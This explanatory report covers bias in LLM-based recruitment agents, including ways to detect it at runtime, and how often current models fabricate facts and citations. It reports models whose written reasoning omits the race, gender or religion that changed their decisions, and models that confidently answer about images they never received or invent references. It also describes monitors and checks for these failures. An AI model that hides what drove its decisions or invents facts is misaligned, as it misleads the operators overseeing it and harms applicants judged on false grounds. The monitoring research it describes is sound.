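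*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which programs simpler than LLMs, which learned only which words occur together, also showed word associations similar to those of people.

Wang and colleagues compared hiring decisions by ten base models and their tuned versions. They found that tuning increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disability by 152%. But the base models had also almost ignored candidates' qualifications, and the tuned models gave qualifications 235% to 352% more weight. A model that chooses almost at random can't show much bias, whatever associations it has learned. Some of the increase in bias may therefore have come from the tuned models understanding the task better, which let associations they had already learned affect their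 choices.

The researchers also examined OLMo 3's tuning data. In the safety portion, examples that advocated equality for disabled people were 34% less common than those that advocated gender equality and 40% less common than those that advocated racial equality. This could explain why disabled candidates did not gain the same advantage, but it is a correlation within one family of models.

The evidence that tuning adds to bias is stronger for age. Bone and colleagues report that tuning lowered older applicants' callback rates by a further 3.6 percentage points on average. IBM's Granite 4 showed no age penalty before tuning and a 10-point penalty afterwards. Results from intermediate versions of OLMo suggested that the effect came from *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns from example answers.

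The base versions of Granite 4 and Google's Gemma 3 penalised Black applicants by about 7 points. Tuning almost eliminated this bias, which probably came from pretraining, but added another in the same study.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes possible causes of dialect bias in both training data and tuning. African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it. Reward models, which judge answers during tuning, are about 4% less accurate on text in that dialect. Neither fact proves what caused the tweet ratings.

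### Choices that never reach the report

Before scoring candidates, a recruitment agent may decide which profiles to open, which employers to look up and which referees to contact. Small differences in how it treats groups at these steps could compound. If members of one group were 5% less likely than those of another to pass each of three steps, they would be about 14% less likely to pass all three (0.95³ ≈ 0.857). The final report would list only the people who remained, so it would not show who had been dropped.

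There is little direct evidence of such accumulation. In one condition of AgentFairBench, Morla and colleagues let the model ask for one more piece of information before deciding and recorded whether it did, which can show whether an agent investigates one group more closely than another. However, the software never supplied the information, and each test was a single call to a model. AgentFairBench therefore measures decisions that agents might make, not how agents behave over a full run with real tools.

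Personal agents make small choices for their users. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations, with 20 invented characters per group. They found 506 situations in which the groups made significantly different choices. In 20 situations with a choice between a formal and an informal channel, such as booking childcare through a website or by text message, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters.

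The 506 cases do not show how common such differences are, because the researchers searched for them and rewrote scenarios that had shown none. Characters played by a model also differ from an agent that works for a real person. But the study suggests how an agent with a stored user profile might make stereotyped assumptions that the user never sees. For example, it could text a nursery instead of reserving a place through the official website.

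An agent may also disadvantage a group through a preference that has nothing to do with who is in it. In the shopping experiments of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a product's position on the page strongly affected whether the agent chose it. The preferred position differed between models, and telling the agent to ignore position barely helped. If a recruitment agent favoured the first CVs in a folder sorted by surname, it would disadvantage any group whose surnames tend to come late in the alphabet.

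### When many employers use the same model

A biased human recruiter affects applicants to one company, and rejected applicants can apply elsewhere. If many companies use the same model, or models with similar biases, the same person may be rejected by all of them.

Bone and colleagues measured this risk across their ten models. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models chose them over a rival less than half the time. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the tuned ones.

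Most of this increase came from tuned models agreeing more about qualifications. That isn't evidence of bias, because a fair group of recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. The evidence of bias is that exclusion rates differed between groups with the same qualifications. The tuned models excluded 20.1% of older applicants on average, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Across all combinations of race, gender and age, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

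The experiment used short, structured profiles and gave every model the same instructions. Real employers write different adverts and set different requirements, which could make their decisions less alike. But companies that buy the same recruitment product may share both the model and its instructions, so their decisions could agree more than those of ten models from ten developers.

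## Can bias be detected while an agent runs?

A check that reads one text at a time can only find bias that the words express. Suppose an agent rejects Adaeze Okafor's job application in a polite letter, explaining that other applicants had managed larger teams, which may be true. The rejection would still be biased if the same CV would have passed under another name, but a check can't tell that from the letter.

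### Guard models

A *guard model* is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, often by category. Granite Guardian, from IBM, has a category for social bias, which IBM defines as "prejudice based on identity or characteristics". It reads a prompt or an output and answers yes or no. IBM trained and tested it only on English text. Version 4.1 has an F1 score of 0.79 on unfamiliar safety tests, according to the model card, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.) The score covers harmful content in general, so it is weak evidence of how well the model detects bias.

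*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, on twelve combined datasets of hateful, stereotyped and unbiased English text. Even with ten labelled examples in its prompt, the model missed 36% of the biased texts and wrongly flagged 19% of the unbiased ones. Its F1 score was 0.90 on a set of hateful posts, but 0.36 on a collection of stereotypes called StereoSet and zero on sentences that linked men or women to particular jobs.

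A much smaller classifier, DeBERTa-v2-XL, missed only 5% of biased texts after training on the same kinds of data, but it wrongly flagged 22% of unbiased ones. If one sentence in 100 in the recruitment reports were biased, about 4% of the sentences it flagged would actually be biased. It would probably do worse in practice, because its training examples came from the same twelve datasets as the test.

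Operators can also use a general-purpose language model as the judge. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six such models and four guard models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks, including harmless mentions of groups. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. The guard models raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful content of kinds they were not designed to detect. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) tested models in simulated conversations and found that biased replies remained after Google's guard model ShieldGemma had filtered the dialogues.

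### Classifiers with biases of their own

A classifier's errors can fall more heavily on some groups than others. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) translated thousands of prompts for image generators into five English dialects and ran them through safety filters. One open-source filter flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English, 43.8% in Chicano English and about 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation tool missed many harmful prompts, detecting 30% of those in standard English and 27% in African American English. These filters screen requests for images, so the exact rates may not carry over to CVs. But the problem extends to language models that label ordinary text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated texts in African American English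 as more toxic.

Guard models also flag text more often when it merely mentions certain groups. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three guard models on sentences from the web. Llama Guard 3 flagged 30.1% of sentences that mentioned women and 19.4% of those that mentioned men. For transgender and cisgender people, the rates were 38.1% and 21.5%. The comparison included only sentences that at least one filter for cleaning training data had already flagged, so the rates for ordinary text should be lower. The sentences about each group also differed in content, which could explain part of the gaps.

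*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) removed that difference by changing only the group in 421 sentence templates. Most gaps in false alarms then disappeared. The remaining problem was slurs that some groups have reclaimed for their own use, which can be hard for classifiers. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), the guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

Wang and Song tested four language models on detecting hate speech in September 2026, and all four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless text) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identically worded statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. An operator who tests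 only a classifier's overall accuracy could overlook such a difference.

### Reading the agent's reasons

If the agent writes down its reasoning before it scores a CV, a check can search that text for signs that race or gender affected the decision, but the evidence suggests that this would miss most cases. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the written reasoning never mentioned either as a factor.

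Arcuschin and colleagues found the same pattern in lending. When a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion as a reason. For one pair of applications with identical finances, the model gave two explanations that would each look reasonable alone. One described the debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle, and the other described it as outweighed by the applicant's good credit.

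A check can also flag bias where there is none. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In lending decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. A search for words about race would flag these responses whether or not race had affected the decision.

A model's stated reasons are more informative when compared across groups. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women in 30 of Wang and Song's templates. In 22 of those, its explanation treated the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but its explanation for the same sentence about at least one other group cited protected status. These explanations may not reflect what caused the decisions, but comparing them shows that the model's stated standard changed with the group.

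### Counterfactual tests on live inputs

The standard behind a counterfactual test is strict. According to *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), a model is fair with respect to an attribute if its output stays the same for every pair of inputs that differ only in that attribute. An operator can test this on real applicants:

1. Save a CV together with everything else the agent received, including its instructions, the job advert and the tool results.
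2. Make a copy that changes only the group marker, such as the name and any pronouns or email address that reveal it.
3. Run the agent on both versions with the saved tool results, and block any action that would affect the outside world, such as sending an email.
4. Repeat both runs several times and record the scores and decisions.
5. Combine the results for many CVs and test whether the changes favour one group.

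Live inputs have an advantage over an artificial test set because they include the employer's real job advert and company description. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after adding such details.

One extra run per applicant doubles the number of runs, and running each of the two versions ten times takes twenty runs per applicant instead of one. Testing one applicant in 20 with a single extra run adds only 5% to the total. This sample can reveal a general pattern, but it leaves most individual decisions unchecked.

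The repetitions matter because an agent's score can vary between identical runs. Suppose Okafor's CV scores 5.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a pass mark of 6. If the scores are normally distributed, the CV passes in about 34% of runs. Two runs with the same name would give opposite decisions about 45% of the time, so a single different decision after changing the name is very weak evidence of bias.

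*McNemar's test*, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, deals with this by counting only the pairs in which the decision changes. Random variation should change about as many decisions in each direction. Suppose an operator tests 1,000 CVs, and 50 pass only with a White name while 20 pass only with a Black name. The pass rates differ by 3 percentage points, and a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests if names had no effect. To check their full procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply biases without mentioning them in its reasoning, and the procedure detected 34 of 40.

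Changing the name on a CV may leave other clues to a person's group. Karvonen and Marks removed names from CVs and added membership of an alumni network from one of four US colleges. Models favoured the two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over Georgetown and Emory. Postcodes can also reveal race. A test that changes only the name may understate the bias, but if the operator also changes the college and postcode, the two versions differ in things that an employer might legitimately consider.

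*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses a language model to decide which other details should change when the group changes. This can produce more consistent records, but the changes depend on that model's assumptions about the group, which may be stereotypes. Automated edits can also introduce unrelated differences. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model check their edits, and it rejected 42% of the factors they had planned to test.

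The test also has to compare the property of the output in which the bias appears. In *TriEval* (2026), all four models scored 0% for bias on paired prompts because the judge rated their answers as similar in sentiment and professionalism. But two of the models consistently described male chief executives as confident and decisive, and female ones as empathetic and collaborative. An operator of the recruitment agent would therefore need to compare its descriptions of candidates as well as their scores.

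Comparing each new decision with past decisions on similar inputs takes less computation because it requires no second run. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) describes such monitors for models whose internal workings are hidden. A monitor like this could flag the gap between Whitmore and Okafor, but a person would still have to judge whether the differences between their CVs justified it. The monitor also needs a sensible measure of similarity and enough similar applicants.

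### Monitoring logged decisions

An operator can check an agent's logs for differences in results between groups, without any extra runs. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who pass. The *four-fifths ratio* is the lower of two groups' selection rates divided by the higher, so rates of 40% and 50% give a ratio of 0.8. US guidelines on hiring generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group.

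Small samples can easily produce or hide such a gap. The number of applicants needed in each group is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true selection rates and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With rates of 50% and 40%, n is about 390. The recruitment agent handles 60 CVs per job, so it would take 13 jobs to reach that number if the groups were equal in size. If one group made up only a tenth of applicants, it would take about 36 jobs.

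Smaller gaps require much more data. Detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 47% takes about 4,360 applicants per group. The ratio of these rates is 0.94, which would pass the four-fifths test. In the McNemar example, 1,000 CVs were enough to detect a gap of the same size, because each CV was compared with itself under a different name and the name changed few decisions. Paired tests are therefore better suited to detecting the gaps of a few percentage points that recent hiring experiments found.

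Frequent checks also raise the risk of false alarms. If an operator tests each week's decisions separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 64%. Arcuschin and colleagues checked their results in stages, but used stricter thresholds in the early stages to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Past results may also predict future ones poorly, because the mix of applicants can change, sometimes in response to the system's decisions. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) shows that a monitor that makes no assumptions about such changes can assess fairness over a finite series of decisions but not over an unlimited one.

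Comparing selection rates between groups requires group labels, which employers often lack. Applicants may decline to state their race or disability, and privacy rules may limit how employers collect or use the answers. Guessing the group from a name makes gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have selection rates of 50% and 40%, and the guesses are wrong for 20% of each group. The measured rates would be 48% and 42%, which raises the ratio of the lower rate to the higher from 0.8 to 0.875.

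Employers in Colorado will soon have a legal reason to keep detailed records of hiring decisions. The state repealed its AI Act in May 2026 and replaced it with a new law (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes the rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November. They presume that an AI score influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed the score before or during the decision. To rebut this, an employer needs evidence of what else the reviewer considered and whether they had the time and authority to disagree. This evidence concerns the quality of human review, so an employer would still need selection rates or counterfactual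 tests to check whether groups had an equal chance.

### Which measure of fairness should an operator monitor?

An operator also has to decide what should be equal. Equal selection rates and equal chances for qualified applicants are both reasonable goals, but they can conflict. Suppose the agent selects only qualified people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
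| Selected applicants | 45 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 30% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 75% | 75% |

Qualified applicants have the same chance of selection in both groups, but the four-fifths ratio is only 0.67. To match group A's selection rate, the agent would have to select 45 people from group B, which has only 40 qualified applicants.

The choice depends partly on how reliable the label "qualified" is. If it comes from past managers' ratings, and those managers underrated group B, giving "qualified" applicants equal chances would preserve the managers' bias. Selection rates do not depend on that label, but they can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as where the employer advertised the job.

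*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* favours counterfactual tests because group statistics are hard to interpret when a model's output varies with context and between runs. But a counterfactual test that changes only the name can miss a rule that harms one group more than another. If the agent marks down every CV with a career break, changing "Claire" to "Daniel" leaves the penalty in place, but the rule will lower women's selection rate if more women have taken breaks. Monitoring selection rates by group alongside the counterfactual tests can reveal this difference, but the operator still has to decide whether the job justifies the rule.

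### Removing race and gender from the activations

Anyone with access to a model's activations can try to prevent bias instead of detecting it. Karvonen and Marks first gave models short texts about people of different races and genders and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction in the space of activations. The software scales this direction to account for how much each activation normally varies, then sets its length to 1. While the model reads a CV, the software changes each activation vector v to

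v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where u is the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. If the averages are 3 and 1, b is 2, so an activation at 3.4 moves to 2, and so does every other activation. The position along this direction then no longer carries information about the group. The software applies the edit to every token in every layer.

In four open models, the edit reduced gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 percentage points to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also reduced the bias linked to a candidate's college, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. This suggests that the models represent race in a similar way whether they infer it from a name or a college.

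The edit lowered Mistral Small 24B's score on the MMLU knowledge test by 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B's by 3.7. A simpler edit, which set the position along the direction to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by other researchers that roughly halved racial bias but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. Their own edit seems more robust, because it worked on real CVs even though they had found the directions with synthetic text.

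The experiments covered only two racial groups and two genders, so an operator would need to find and test more directions for age, disability or dialect. The edit would also leave the rule about career breaks in place, because the model could apply that rule without representing gender. An operator would still need counterfactual tests or selection rates to know whether the edit worked.

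## How often do current models state false things with confidence?

Fabrications are easier to count than biased decisions because they can be visible in a single answer. But a model's measured fabrication rate depends on how hard the questions are, whether the model can search, whether it may abstain, and what the tester counts as an error.

The effect of abstention is easy to miss. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 600 of them right.

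| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 380 | 100 |
| Abstentions | 20 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 38% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 39% | 14% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 95% | 25% |

The models have the same accuracy, but model A makes almost four times as many false statements. A tester could reasonably call any of the last three rows the fabrication rate, so model A's rate could be reported as 38%, 39% or 95%. Real models differ this much in how often they abstain. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini abstained on 1% of SimpleQA questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini on 52%.

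An agent's error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per report. If 1% of an agent's claims are false and the errors are independent, a report with 60 claims has a 45% chance of containing at least one false claim.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in late 2026

The most recent independent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't lower it.

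Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It abstained or gave a partly correct answer on the other 9%. Artificial Analysis defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which is roughly 57% for Fable 5.2.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but they gave fewer correct answers. Fable 5.2, at different settings, holds the top three places by net score. The lowest of the three scored 64, so a model ranked below them with a 4% hallucination rate can have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest hallucination rate, 8%. Small models usually know far fewer facts, so its rate is probably low because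 it abstained from most questions.

For the recruitment agent, Gemini's pattern may be safer. If the agent reports that the files contain no information about Zielinski's certificates, the head of operations can phone him to ask, but if it invents a certificate, he could get the job because of it.

Earlier results from the same benchmark show how quickly the rates have changed. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, and rounding could shift the last column by several points.

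| Model | Period | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | About September 2026 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

According to Artificial Analysis, the best models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark started in November 2025. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The table therefore probably understates the improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

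Most of that improvement came from answering more questions correctly. If Fable 5.2 had still given a wrong answer to 73% of the questions it didn't get right, it would have been wrong on about 15% of all questions. By this rough estimate, answering more questions correctly accounts for about 9 points of the 12-point fall, and abstaining on a larger share of the rest accounts for about 3. Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the improvement, because the average net score of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions.

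### Ordinary questions, with search

Error rates are much lower when a model answers everyday questions and can look things up. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), OpenAI used prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and had another language model with web access check the answers for factual errors. With browsing switched on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in all five fields tested, which included law, tax and current news.

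Comparing this figure with Fable 5.2's 12% does not show that the older model was more reliable, because Artificial Analysis chooses difficult questions and tests recall, whereas OpenAI used typical questions and allowed searches. OpenAI also tested its own product, and its grader may have missed some errors and would have passed lucky guesses.

### Right once, but not every time

An agent may perform the same kind of step hundreds of times, so an operator needs to know how consistently a model gets it right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

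The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would be right on all four variants in a family, four times each, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Another model could solve nearly every family at least once but only 18.6% of them consistently.

If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 attempts at a question right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The actual average is much higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Repeating a question may therefore not expose an error, since the model can get it wrong again.

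Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the results do not give the error rate for easy questions in general. People also made mistakes, with 90.8% of individual human answers correct on the questions that four volunteers tried. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, so the test is more relevant to an agent that reads scanned CVs than to one that reads plain text. The grading marks each answer only as right or not right, so it does not separate false statements from abstentions.

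### Fabricated references in published research

Benchmarks test a model alone, but in practice people can correct its output before it spreads. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many invented references still end up in scientific papers. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

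References suit such an audit because a cited work either exists or doesn't. The researchers looked up each title in an index built from two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. After they removed entries that weren't academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, 1.54% still had no match. They then searched for those on Google Scholar.

Some references had no match even before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors or because the databases did not cover the source. This unmatched share stayed roughly constant from 2020 until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used it as their baseline and counted only the excess above it as fabricated. The excess appeared in 2023 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 it had reached these levels:

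| Collection | Excess unmatched references, share of all references | Estimated number in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total, and its estimate comes from a 10% sample of papers.

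Most affected papers mix a few invented references with many real ones, so a few careless authors do not explain the increase. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points.

The invented references also favour scholars who are already well known. Many list authors who don't seem to exist, but the real people they name had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The authors were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names, though Zhao and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. A likely reason for the bias towards well-known scholars is that their names occur more often in the training text, which would fit Niimi's results for first authors.

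Preprint moderation and journal publication removed few of the fabricated references. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions passed moderation. Moderators do not systematically check references, although the manuscripts they rejected had 4.5 times the rate of non-existent references found in accepted ones. Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, where 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

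### What the excess can and cannot establish

An excess of unmatched references gives an estimate of how many are fabricated but does not identify which ones. Suppose 1% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% have none now. Out of 100,000 references, 1,400 would be unmatched, and the estimate would be 400 fabrications, with no way to tell which 400. An editor who accused authors of fabricating every unmatched reference would be wrong in most cases.

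The estimate also assumes that the baseline would have stayed the same without language models. If authors had started to cite more sources that the databases don't cover, and this alone had raised the unmatched share to 1.2%, only 200 of the references would be fabricated. This change is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the rate is higher in papers whose wording suggests AI assistance and in fields that use AI more. But these are correlations, and people can invent references too.

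Other limits make the estimate too low. The audit checks only for titles that do not exist, so it misses real papers cited for claims they do not contain. Zhao and colleagues believe this error is more common and harder to detect.

The audit does not measure how often models fabricate references, either, because its percentages include references that people found without AI and exclude fabricated ones that authors noticed and deleted. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated, depending on the model and the time of the test.

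### Answers about files that never arrived

Sometimes an attachment that an agent needs fails to load. Suppose the recruitment agent has to enter the year on a scanned certificate, but the scan is missing. It should report the missing file, but many models would make up a year instead.

OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and asked the questions anyway. Its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. These are the company's own results, published on 7 August 2025 in *Introducing GPT‑5*, its announcement of o3's successor.

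Later versions did worse than GPT-5. In its December 2025 system card, OpenAI split the test by how strictly the prompt prescribed the form of the answer, such as "Only output an integer":

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic, responses labelled deceptive | 7.7% | 1.6% |

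OpenAI says GPT-5.2 put following the required format ahead of abstaining. This could explain the difference between 88.8% and 54%, but not the rise from 34.1% to 54% under the lenient format. The 9% for GPT-5 may not be directly comparable, because the earlier announcement did not separate the two formats.

The last row comes from software that reads the models' reasoning and looks for several kinds of misleading response, including fabricated facts and citations. The rate in ordinary use fell by almost four-fifths, while the rate for missing images rose sharply. The overall improvement could easily mislead an operator whose agent handles many attachments.

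Other developers' models have the same weakness. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports on a Stanford study in which models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70% to 80% of their scores on image benchmarks without the images. They also described visual details that did not exist. A plausible answer about a scan is therefore poor evidence that the model received the scan.

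These models are all about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. With any model, the operator's software can check that a file has loaded before calling the model. It can also accept "missing" as a valid entry, so the required format does not force the model to supply a year.

### Invented cases in court

Legal citations, like academic references, are easy to look up, yet false ones still reach judges. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by 28 October. The total includes only cases that someone noticed and reported, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate.

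In July 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, admitted that it had cited AI-generated precedents in an extradition appeal. Solicitors Journal's *Tobosaru v Romania* reports that the judge recorded in the judgment that the CPS had relied on them. A CPS lawyer had cited two non-existent cases in a document the previous year, according to Legal Futures. A junior barrister copied them into a second document, and nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to allow the appeal. Lawyers on both sides found the errors before the main hearing, so the errors did not affect the result, but senior managers then had to review 78 cases that the same CPS lawyer had handled.

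The High Court dealt with another non-existent precedent that autumn, in [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin). A prosecutor's written reasons for continuing a case against a child referred three times to a supposed 2024 decision called *R v J*. The prosecutor later said the citation was an error for *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called this explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome. The question was whether the legal principles in the written reasons were correct, and several of them were uncontroversial.

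The court did not say how *R v J* came to be in the document, so this case is not evidence that AI invented the citation. It shows that a false citation can accompany a correct statement. Checking only whether the statement is true would miss the false citation, and checking only the citation would not show whether the decision was sound.

Invented sources also appear in work by large firms that can afford to check them. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes a publication by the accounting firm KPMG that was full of AI hallucinations.

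### Is fabrication fading as models improve?

Models have become much better at answering short factual questions. The best net score on AA-Omniscience rose from just above zero to 67 in about a year, even though the questions became harder. Long answers have also improved. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 produced about one-sixth as many hallucinations as o3 on two tests of long-form writing.

The reference audit seems to be the strongest evidence that fabrication persists. Zhao and colleagues found "no signs of plateauing", although models had gained search tools and better reasoning over the same period. However, more researchers were using AI to find references. If the number of AI-generated references triples while the share that is invented halves, the number of invented references still rises by 50%. The audit therefore shows that the problem grew, but not that models became less reliable.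 Its data also end in 2025, before the release of the models with the best results on AA-Omniscience.

Error rates may also stay high because the tasks get harder, even if the rate on any fixed task is falling. Artificial Analysis drops questions that most models can answer, and users tend to give better models more difficult work. Harder tasks can't explain the missing-image results, because GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on the same test.

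Length is a bigger problem for agents. If an agent made a tenth as many errors per claim but wrote reports ten times as long, about the same share of its reports would contain a false claim. Assuming errors are independent, that share is 45% both for reports with 60 claims and a 1% error rate and for reports with 600 claims and a 0.1% error rate. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a benchmark of 120 legal tasks, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

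There is good evidence that current models make fewer errors per question, but much less evidence about errors per finished task. An operator can measure errors per task by having people check every claim in a random sample of the agent's reports and record the share of claims that are false and the share of reports that contain at least one false claim.

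## Can a model's own signals reveal a fabrication?

Human reviewers can measure how often an agent fabricates, but they work too slowly to stop a false claim before the agent emails it. A runtime check has only seconds and often has no outside source to consult. Without one, it has to rely on signals from the model itself, such as its stated confidence, the variation between its answers, its token probabilities and its activations.

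### Stated confidence

The easiest check to deploy is to ask the model to rate its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. A model is *calibrated* if these ratings match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true.

Suppose the recruitment agent reports ten dates, gives each one a confidence of 95% and gets seven right. Researchers would describe its calibration with three measures:

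- The *calibration gap* is average confidence minus accuracy, here 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others.
- *Expected calibration error* reduces this problem. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the size of the gap in each bin and averages the results, weighted by the number of answers. All ten dates fall into one bin, so the error is also 0.25.
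- The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here it is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. Lower is better.

If the agent had assigned 70% confidence to every date, the gap would be zero and the Brier score would fall to 0.21. But the operator couldn't tell which three dates were wrong, and the AUROC would be 0.5. A runtime check needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and good average calibration doesn't guarantee that.

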